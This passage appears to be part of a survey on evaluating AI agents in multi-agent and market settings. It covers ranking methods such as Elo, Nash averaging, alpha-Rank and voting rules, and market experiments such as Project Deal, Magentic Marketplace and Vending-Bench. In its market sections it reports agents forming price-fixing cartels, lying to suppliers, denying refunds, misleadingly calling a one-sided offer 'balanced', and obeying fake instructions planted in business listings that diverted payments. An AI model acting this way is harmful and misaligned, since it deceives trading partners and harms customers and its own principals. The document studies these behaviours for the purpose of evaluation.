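Collusion like that between Anthropic's sellers scores well on every measure in this section if testers count only the colluding agents. For example, two sellers might have a cost of 10 per item and face ten buyers, six who would pay up to 20 for one item and four who would pay up to 15. If the sellers compete, the price is 11 and all ten people buy, but if they collude, the price is 16 and only six buy.

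| | Price of 11 | Price of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's gain | 5 | 18 |
| Equality between the sellers | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the sellers' gains | 25 | 324 |
| All buyers' gains | 70 | 24 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 80 | 60 |

The sellers more than triple their profits and share them equally. Including the buyers' gains in the total reveals the harm here, but it doesn't always. If all ten buyers were willing to pay 20, they would all still buy at the higher price, and the total would stay at 100 even though 50 of it moved from buyers to sellers. Testers therefore need to report the buyers' gains separately.

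A test can measure cooperation and effectiveness together only if it includes the people whom the agents' cooperation might harm. Many laboratory market tests use a formula in place of customers, and a team of coding agents may save time by leaving problems for a maintainer who is not part of the test. Before scoring cooperation, testers have to list everyone affected, including anyone the cooperating agents have excluded.

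### A weighted sum, a minimum or a frontier

People who need to choose an agent often want one number anyway. The simplest is a weighted sum, with w as the weight on the agent's own gain:

score = w · (own gain) + (1 − w) · (partner's gain)

In the four-agent example, C wins if the weight w is below about 0.55, and A wins if it is above about 0.58. B, which gives both parties a good deal, wins only in the narrow range between. If B's deal were worth 42 to each party instead of 45, B would not win at any weight, even though no other agent would be better for both parties. A weighted sum tends to favour extremes because a large gain for one party can always make up for a small gain for the other.

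*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures in this way, with the most weight on survival and on avoiding overuse. This weighting is reasonable if collapse is the main concern. But the imaginary group whose members each catch 1 ton a month would get full marks on every heavily weighted measure, so readers still need the separate figures.

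Another option is to set a minimum for one measure and rank the agents that meet it by another. If the partner must get at least 40 units, B has the highest own gain among the agents that qualify. A minimum of 10 would select A, and one of 50 would select C. Setting a minimum is as much a value judgement as choosing weights, but a minimum is easier to explain to the people affected, and it prevents an agent from making up for serious harm to them with a large profit for its principal. But it treats a result just above the minimum very differently from one just below, which matters when the measurements are noisy.

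Testers can postpone the judgement by reporting a frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats for both parties. In the example, the frontier is A, B and C. Readers can then apply their own priorities. But the frontier becomes less selective as testers add parties and measures, because an agent stays on it by being best for any one party or on any one measure. For example, an agent that always gives everything away would be on the frontier if no other agent was as generous.

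The two methods work well together. Testers can publish every party's gains along with the frontier, and whoever chooses an agent can then apply a minimum they set before seeing the results. A buyer of negotiation agents might reject any agent that leaves its partners worse off than no deal would, then choose the one that earns the most from those that remain.

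## How can agents be ranked when each one's score depends on the others?

Testers can rank agents by averaging their results against a chosen set of opponents, but the order then depends on the set. An agent's score on a static test stays the same whoever else takes it, but adding one agent to a tournament can change the order of all the others. Several rating methods reduce this problem, but none removes it completely.

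### Elo ratings

The most widely used method is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player i a single number, the rating r_i. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the ratings give the score to expect when i plays j:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76, and one who is 400 points ahead expects 0.91. After each match, the rating moves towards the result:

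new r_i = r_i + K · (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant, originally 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player 200 points ahead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

Leaderboards for AI models often use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same curve as Elo but fits all the ratings at once. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the language-model leaderboard LMArena uses Bradley–Terry and converts the results to Elo's scale. Unlike Elo, which gives recent matches more weight, Bradley–Terry weights all matches equally, which makes sense only if the models do not change.

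Both methods assume that a single number can measure each player's skill. Under the formula, the odds that one player beats another depend only on the difference between their ratings. If A beats B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C two times in three (2 to 1), the odds multiply, so any ratings that fit both results also predict that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, whatever the actual results between A and C.

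### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rock, paper, scissors violates this assumption. Each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating. It then predicts even odds for every match between different moves, although the result of each is certain.

Cycles also occur among game-playing programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined eight Go programs, including the commercial program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One AlphaGo version relied on a value network, which judges positions, and the other on a policy network, which proposes moves. The table shows how often the program in each row beat the program in each column.

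| | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | – | 70% | 40% |
| Policy version | 30% | – | 100% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – |

Elo ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance against the value version, and the value version a 58% chance against Zen, but the value version beat the policy version and lost to Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues correctly predicted the winner in all three pairings by giving each program two extra numbers to describe its place in cycles. However, programs described by three numbers no longer have an obvious order.

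Cycles can be common among agents of similar strength. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained 50 agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens and had them all play each other. Among the top 20, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled every pairing. Some of the observed cycles may be due to chance, since the game involves a lot of luck and the weaker agent in a near-even pairing can easily come out ahead.

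Which agent ranked first also depended on whether Ananda Kumar counted games won or opponents beaten. The agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by opponents beaten, because it beat weak agents by wide margins and lost narrowly to several strong ones.

### Entering the same agent twice

Averages have another weakness, which is that entering a copy of one agent can change the scores of the others. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each agent wins one of its two matches, so all three average one half. Now enter C a second time under another name. The two copies draw with each other and get the same results against everyone else, so B's average rises to two thirds and A's falls to one third.

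| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against C's copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | ½ | 1/2 |
| C's copy | 1 | 0 | ½ | – | 1/2 |

B now leads only because the agent it beats is in the tournament twice. Elo ratings have the same fault, because when every agent plays the same number of matches, the ratings depend on each agent's total score. A developer could exploit this by entering several versions of an agent that loses to the developer's main entry. The same distortion can also happen by accident, because many agents run on the same few models.

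Copies of an agent can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the tournament, Elo fits the many close matches against B and predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time.

### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

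Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using weights from an imaginary game in which two people each pick an agent to play for them without seeing the other's choice. Each person may choose at random, with any probabilities. The weights are their probabilities at a Nash equilibrium, where neither person can gain by changing only their own.

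With one copy each of A, B and C, the equilibrium is to pick each a third of the time. When C is there twice, its two copies share its third. Any split would do, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, which gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and the two copies of C 1/6 each. Counting a match against oneself as a draw, the weighted averages are:

A: 1/3 · ½ + 1/3 · 1 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 0 = ½

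B: 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · ½ + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 1 = ½

C: 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · ½ + 1/6 · ½ = ½

All the agents tie, as they did before the copy was added. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate, but the weights are the same.) If one agent has better than even odds against every other, it gets all the weight, and the method rates the rest only by how they do against it. Weak agents therefore cannot inflate anyone's rating, and testers can include every agent they have.

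The method can also choose opponents for later tests. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used it to pick a fixed set of evaluation teams from ten that earlier training had produced.

The main drawback of Nash averaging is that it may ignore most of the data. It can weight tasks as well as agents, with one side picking an agent and the other picking a task that is hard for it. Lanctot and colleagues applied this version to eight agents' scores on 54 Atari video games. Four games received all the weight, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that moved at random, four games again received all the weight, but only one of them, Breakout, was among the original four. Adding new entrants can therefore change the result substantially, even though adding copies of existing ones does not.

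Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from testers, who may have good reasons to care about a task that the equilibrium gives no weight. A slight change in win rates can also turn a tie into a clear lead. The method applies only to two-sided games of pure conflict, which excludes most settings where cooperation matters.

### Ranking by evolution

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, wanted a method that would also work with more than two players, unequal roles and mixed motives. They rank agents by how well each would survive in a simulated population:

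1. Copies of one agent fill the whole population.
2. One member switches to a different agent.
3. Members tend to copy whoever earns more, so the newcomer eventually either takes over or dies out.
4. The process repeats indefinitely, and an agent's score is the share of time for which it fills the population.

The probability that a newcomer takes over is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

where d is the newcomer's payoff minus the existing agent's, m is the size of the population and α controls how strongly success attracts copying. If d is 0, the probability is 1/m. In a population of 50 with α at 0.1, a newcomer that earns 2 points more takes over 18% of the time, an equal one 2% of the time, and one that earns 2 points less about once in 100,000 tries.

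In rock, paper, scissors, the population keeps moving round the cycle and spends a third of its time on each move, so α-Rank reports a three-way tie. Once α is set, α-Rank always gives a single answer, whereas a game may have many Nash equilibria, and finding even one can be impractical with more than two players.

The main work in using α-Rank is collecting the payoffs, because it needs a result for every possible line-up, and the number of line-ups grows very quickly with the number of places. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare 16 algorithms in games with up to four players. A four-player game has 16⁴ = 65,536 possible line-ups, or 3,876 if it doesn't matter who sits where.

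α-Rank also does not solve the problem of copies. In the example with two copies of C, a population of A can lose its place to either copy, so it lasts only half as long as a population of B or of C. With strong selection, the population spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the other three entries. B leads again because C was entered twice.

### Treating each task as a voter

A quite different approach borrows from elections. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task, or each game played, as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and then combine the rankings with a voting rule. A contest with five events might end like this:

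| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | A | B |

Across five events, C finishes ahead of A in three and ahead of B in three. A finishes ahead of B in four but ahead of C in only two. If each comparison counts as a match, A and C both win six out of ten, so Elo rates them equally. They also tie under a voting rule that counts first places. C wins under a rule that selects the Condorcet winner, which is the agent that beats every other one head to head.

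Voting needs no common scale, so testers can combine a time in seconds with a profit in dollars. They also decide how much each task matters by giving it more or fewer votes. But voting ignores margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Testers also have to choose a voting rule, and no rule that picks winners without using chance can guarantee two properties that both seem reasonable to require. The first is that a Condorcet winner always wins. The second is that an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the two sets combined.

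Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which guarantees both by giving each agent a probability of being chosen. It finds these probabilities by solving a game like the one in Nash averaging, using vote margins as the payoffs. It is also unaffected by copies of an agent. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners, run the rule again on the remaining agents and repeat.

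Researchers compared voting rules with Elo on 31,049 online games between people of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and betrayal. Each method ranked the players using most of the games, then predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents a player beats head to head, had the lowest error and was significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, another common voting rule, was significantly worse than Elo, so the choice of voting rule matters. Nash averaging and α-Rank could not be used because they need a full table of line-ups, which for 52,958 players would have had more than 10³² entries.

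The organisers of the Concordia contest used Elo because their settings varied at random and raw scores were not comparable. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are closely matched, as many of theirs were. They therefore recalculated the rankings with three voting rules: repeated maximal lotteries, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. The same three agents ranked highest under every method.

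Agreement between the ranking methods shows that the result does not depend on how the organisers combined the match scores. But every method used the same matches, so the same agents might not lead with different co-players.

### Game-theoretic ratings for language models

On LMArena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The models do not respond to each other, but their ratings still depend on which other models and prompts are included. A popular type of prompt can have the same effect as the second copy of C, raising the ratings of models that are good at it.

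*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of leaderboard as a game with three players. Two pick models, and the third picks a prompt and scores higher when the prompt clearly separates the two models. A model's rating is how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it at an equilibrium of this game. Like Nash averaging, the calculation spreads weight over copies so that they don't count twice.

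Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first, so they warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers and that the ranking is not objective. The experiment was meant to test how stable the rankings were, so they added repeated copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen sharply by 250 extra prompts, while its equilibrium ranking stayed first even with 500.

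One simulation examined what happens when developers build models to score well. Under Elo, each new model improved mainly at the skill most common among the prompts, while under equilibrium ratings the models improved across several skills. The simulation is simple, but it suggests that a rating method can influence which abilities developers work on.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first rating that copies cannot change in games with any number of players and any mixture of motives. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan σ for all the players that none of them would gain by abandoning for one fixed choice. Among such plans, the method looks for the most stable. The rating of choice a′ for player p is

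rating = Σ_a σ(a) · [G_p(a′, others' choices in a) − G_p(a)]

where G_p is the player's payoff and a is a full set of choices. It is the player's average gain from switching to a′, so it is never above 0.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Plain averages and Elo ranked the models in almost identical orders. Deviation ratings tied four models for first place (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), because each was especially good at something different. These models are now old, but the result shows how the method ranks models when none is best at everything.

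An agent can have a high deviation rating without being good for the others. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the only stable plan is for both players to defect. Defection is rated 0 because switching to it changes nothing, and cooperation is rated −1 because a player who switches to it loses a point. The method therefore ranks the defector first, although two defectors get a third of what two cooperators would.

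Elo has a related problem, because it records every match as a win, a draw or a loss, even when both sides do well. Tit-for-tat would therefore do badly, as it did when Rapoport and colleagues counted matches won. Testers who care about cooperation have to rate agents by their returns, or rate the group's returns separately.

A single ranking may also hide disagreement among users. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that maximal lotteries can favour a model that does very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. Their alternative seeks the best worst-case result across plausible mixtures of preferences, and reports a set of winners instead of a ranking.

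### When the population keeps changing

All of these methods start from a list of agents, but the agents in use change constantly. The Go programs from earlier show what this does to a ranking. If x_j is the share of opponents using program j, and p_ij is program i's win rate against it, then

expected score of i = Σ_j x_j · p_ij

The table gives the expected scores in three populations, counting a match between two copies as even.

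| Population | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% value version, 10% each of the others | 51% | 39% | **53%** |
| 80% policy version, 10% each of the others | **65%** | 53% | 11% |
| 80% Zen, 10% each of the others | 44% | **88%** | 46% |

Each program is the best choice in one of the three populations. Publishing a ranking could also make it out of date. If most people chose Zen because it led in the first population, they would create the third, where the policy version does far better.

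Nash averaging and α-Rank don't require data on which agents are in the current population, but they do rely on assumptions about the future one. Nash averaging assumes that opponents will be chosen to be hard to beat, and α-Rank assumes that people will copy whatever earns more. Neither assumption reliably predicts which agents people will use, because users also choose by price, habit and what their employer has bought.

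Developers can also tune an agent to the current population. In the GLEE Competition, agents bargain, negotiate and persuade, and the competition scores each result as a percentile of earlier play in the same situation. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026, *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*) entered a program that used no language model during play and based its demands on that earlier play. When they replayed its games, this adjustment accounted for 274 to 330 points of its average bargaining rating. Their account finished 26th of 71, so tuning was not enough to win. The points it added reflect knowledge of one pool of opponents and might disappear with another.

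Conversely, among Ananda Kumar's agents, those that had often trained against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for every outside opponent, including two language models, to beat. Yet they finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents.

An organiser can at least keep the rating scale from drifting as new agents join. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena fixes the average rating of models that have not changed, so that newcomers do not move the reference point. Game Arena also gives each game the same total weight, so that games with many matches do not dominate, and publishes a separate ranking for each game.

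Game Arena also saves money by scheduling fewer matches between two models once its confidence about which is stronger exceeds 95%. This cut the number of matches by about 62%. However, the confidence comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, which assumes that a single number can describe each model's skill in a given game. If the lower-ranked of two models tends to beat the higher-ranked one, the scheduler could stop before there are enough matches to show it.

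A table of pairings is more useful than a ranking when there are few agents, when the results contain cycles, or when the reader knows which other agents to expect. A company choosing a negotiating agent could weight the columns by how often its suppliers use each agent, and change the weights when suppliers switch agents. In mixed-motive settings, each cell can hold both parties' returns, so the reader can see which agents do well by leaving their partners worse off.

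Tables of results become impractical as the number of agents grows. Fifty agents make 1,225 pairs, and a seven-player game has far more line-ups than anyone could test. A ranking is then the only manageable summary. It is fair if the ratings predict matches that weren't used to fit them and if there are few cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither a ranking nor a table can show how a new agent will do before it has played, or whether the existing agents will change their behaviour once it arrives.

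## What do markets of agents show that solo tests miss?

Markets of agents show how much an agent's gains depend on the agents it trades with, and that decisions that seem sensible individually can leave everyone poorer. In recent experiments, people with weaker agents got worse prices, well-informed agents demanded so much that profitable trades fell through, and competing sellers agreed to fix prices. Testing the same agents alone would have missed most of these results.

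### Why markets suit this kind of test

Markets are convenient for evaluation because the gains are easy to count. Suppose a seller will accept $20 or more for a lamp and a buyer will pay up to $50. A price of p gives the seller a gain of p − 20 and the buyer a gain of 50 − p, which add up to 30. Both sides want a deal, but they want different prices, so their motives are mixed. A tester can score each agent by its own gain and the whole market by total welfare, which is the sum of the agents' gains.

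A solo test can check whether an agent understands these figures, or let it haggle with a script. But the choice of opponents largely decides which agent wins, as in Axelrod's tournaments. An agent that always asks for $49 gets nearly everything from a scripted buyer that accepts any price up to $50, and nothing from a buyer that walks away from lopsided offers.

### Strong and weak agents in one market

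The most realistic of these experiments used people's own belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell things for them, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack. Nobody could step in once trading started.

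Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

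The real market could not show what a weak agent costs its owner, since nobody had one. A solo test would presumably have placed Opus above Haiku, but it would not have shown how much money the difference was worth or who would lose it. Comparing the two models in the market gave these estimates:

| Effect of having an Opus agent instead of a Haiku agent | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
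| Price received for the same item, as a seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item, as a buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The median item sold for $12, so a Haiku agent cost its owner about a fifth of a typical price on each trade. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Such differences don't change total welfare, so a tester who measured only total welfare would also have missed them.

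Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap estimated for the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences between the items sold.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. They also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

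Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform.

All the participants were volunteers from the same company, and some told their agents to be nice because they would be dealing with colleagues. Anthropic also did not make the market especially competitive. Among strangers with more at stake, a gap between models could be larger, and agents might try tactics that none used in this market.

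### Knowing the owner and trading well

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. The agent may have traded poorly, or it may have learned too little from a ten-minute interview. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured these two problems separately.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another to find each person a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent agreed with its owner about which of two books ranked higher in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

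The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. A solo test could have found that weakness, since comparing two rankings doesn't require a market. But a market was needed to show that trading was the smaller problem, which helps a developer decide whether to improve the interview or the negotiation.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions. Both experiments relied on Anthropic's staff, who are probably better than most people at explaining to a model what they want.

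### When more information makes a market poorer

Missing information held the agents back in Project Swap, but more information does not always help. A perfect decision-maker acting alone can never lose by learning more, because it can ignore what it learns. In a market, information about one party also changes what the other parties demand.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues measured this in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), using ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the main experiments, each model traded with copies of itself, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain. Only the information in the agents' prompts changed. The two most informative conditions were coarse information, where agents knew roughly how the other side's preferences were ordered, and full information, where they knew the exact values and costs.

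One setting was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers all name their prices at the same time:

1. Three buyers each submit a bid, and three sellers each submit an asking price.
2. Software ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asking prices from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order.
3. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Otherwise it does not trade.

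For example, take a buyer who values an item at 90 and a seller whose cost is 30. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks for 50, they trade at 60 and gain 30 each. Now suppose each learns the other's figure. The seller asks for 80 because the buyer could pay 90, and the buyer bids 40 because the seller could accept 30. They don't trade and miss out on the combined gain of 60, although either price might have worked well against a more accommodating partner.

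Something similar happened to several models. The table shows total gains as a share of the maximum possible, in the auctions and in a second setting where two agents negotiated to swap resources.

| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
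| Swap, two resources | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap, two resources | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swap, two resources | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swap, ten resources | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |

To find out where the gains went, Erdogan and colleagues separated the opportunities that agents identified from the trades they completed:

lost gains = Q − W

In the auctions, W is the share of the available gains that the agents achieved. Q is the share they would have achieved if every profitable pair formed by their prices had traded. With full information, Q stayed above 99% for Opus 5.5 while W fell to 64.1%. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but some pairs' prices no longer allowed a trade. Opus 5.5 would probably have scored very well on a solo test of whether it can recognise a worthwhile trade. A solo test that supplied the buyer's exact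 value and asked for a profitable price might even have rewarded the demands that prevented trades in the auction.

Some models benefited from full information in the swaps because it helped them find better exchanges, especially when there were more exchanges to consider. With ten resources, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models and barely changed them for GPT-6 Sol. With only two resources, a rough idea of the other side's preferences was often enough, and agents mainly learned from exact values how much more they could demand. When GPT-6 Sol traded in the two-resource markets where the second agent had the better chance to demand more, full information raised that agent's gain by 11.1 points and cut the first agent's by 22.5.

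A third setting, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over one item, shows why counting deals is not enough. If c is the seller's cost, v the buyer's value and p the price, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

When Grok 4.7 agents could exchange up to six messages, full information raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But the agreements became less equal, because whoever made the first offer took most of the gains. Sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. The average score of the agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale where an equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no deal scores 0.

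Agents could also mislead their partners about who was gaining. In one conversation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", though it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner objected, and they settled on a fairer deal.

The harm depends on who receives the information. In another test, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator, told to maximise the pair's total gains and propose a trade that each agent could accept or reject. The mediator did best with full information, which brought total gains close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. The mediated version also changed the objective and the rules of the conversation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of giving the information to a mediator.

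These results could have come from testing copies of one model, for example if every copy of Opus 5.5 overreached in the same way. Erdogan and colleagues therefore tried all six pairings of four different models. In the auctions, full information lowered the total for every pairing, by between 4.9 and 14.6 points. None of the pairings included Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7, the models with the largest losses, so the results don't show how much those losses would shrink with other partners. The goods were also imaginary, and unlike the agents in Project Swap, each agent knew exactly what everything was worth to it.

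### The first offer wins

Auctions and one-to-one haggling leave out finding someone to trade with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that includes this step. Customers' agents search for a business, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The businesses' agents answer and make the offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

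Each customer wants particular items and features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth

utility = V · F − P

where P is the price, V is what meeting the customer's needs is worth, and F is 1 if the purchase meets all of them and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with everything the customer asked for yields $22, while paying $15 at one without outdoor seating yields −$15. Adding up the utilities of all customers gives consumer welfare.

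When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to search for themselves, and it fell further as searches returned more results. Going from three results to 100 lowered it by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44% for GPT-5, though that model ran with minimal reasoning.

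The clearest difference from a solo test is in how the order of options affects agents' choices. Bansal and colleagues gave agents lists of three identical businesses in varying order, and the strongest models chose each position about equally often. A static shopping test with a fixed list would therefore have found no bias. But when offers arrived one after another from businesses' agents, every model strongly favoured the first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 100% of the time in some conditions.

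The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but in the weakest case GPT-4.1 chose the first offer from contractors only 4.5 times as often as the third. If the offers were as interchangeable as the businesses in the list test, taking the first also did the customer no harm. But the customer loses out when a better offer arrives later, and taking the first offer gives businesses a reason to invest in fast replies instead of good food.

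Some businesses' descriptions contained manipulation, such as invented awards, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. The fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Detecting this kind of manipulation doesn't require a market, because a static test can include the same false text, but a market also shows how much money honest businesses lose.

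These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may wait longer. The businesses and customers were invented, and the agents on both sides could not learn from earlier purchases. In a lasting market, a customer's agent might learn that waiting brings better results.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has solo and competitive versions of its vending-machine test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The headline score is the average of five runs. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

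Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location, so they compete for customers. Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this setting. The solo version could not have revealed this because it has no competitors to collude with. It could have revealed lies to suppliers, but only to someone who read the transcripts, because the score measures only money.

In a later run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

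Sellers have the same incentive to undercut one another as in the three-seller game that Huang and colleagues ran. If customers buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices match, a seller that undercuts the other two by a cent nearly triples its profit. Breaking the promise saved customers only one cent, and keeping it would have meant honouring a cartel. Agents that could message one another also colluded quickly in Anthropic's pricing game.

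Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, so Sol's trick did not win the competition.

Andon Labs has found across several generations of Claude that better conduct and higher earnings do not always go together. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as better behaved than its predecessors but worse at making money in both the solo and the competitive test, so the balances alone would suggest a step backwards. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often.

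The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

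An agent may not need such methods to win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, so this account is not neutral. Most of the evidence about conduct in Arena also comes from striking episodes, so it does not show how often a model behaves this way.

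### A town where money stops moving

A market can fail even when no agent cheats and nearly every transaction goes through. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated 100 agents living in the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Software recorded every rupee, so the researchers could follow money from tourists to businesses to workers.

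They compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours, on average, with runs in which six arrived every hour. Each run lasted two simulated weeks.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
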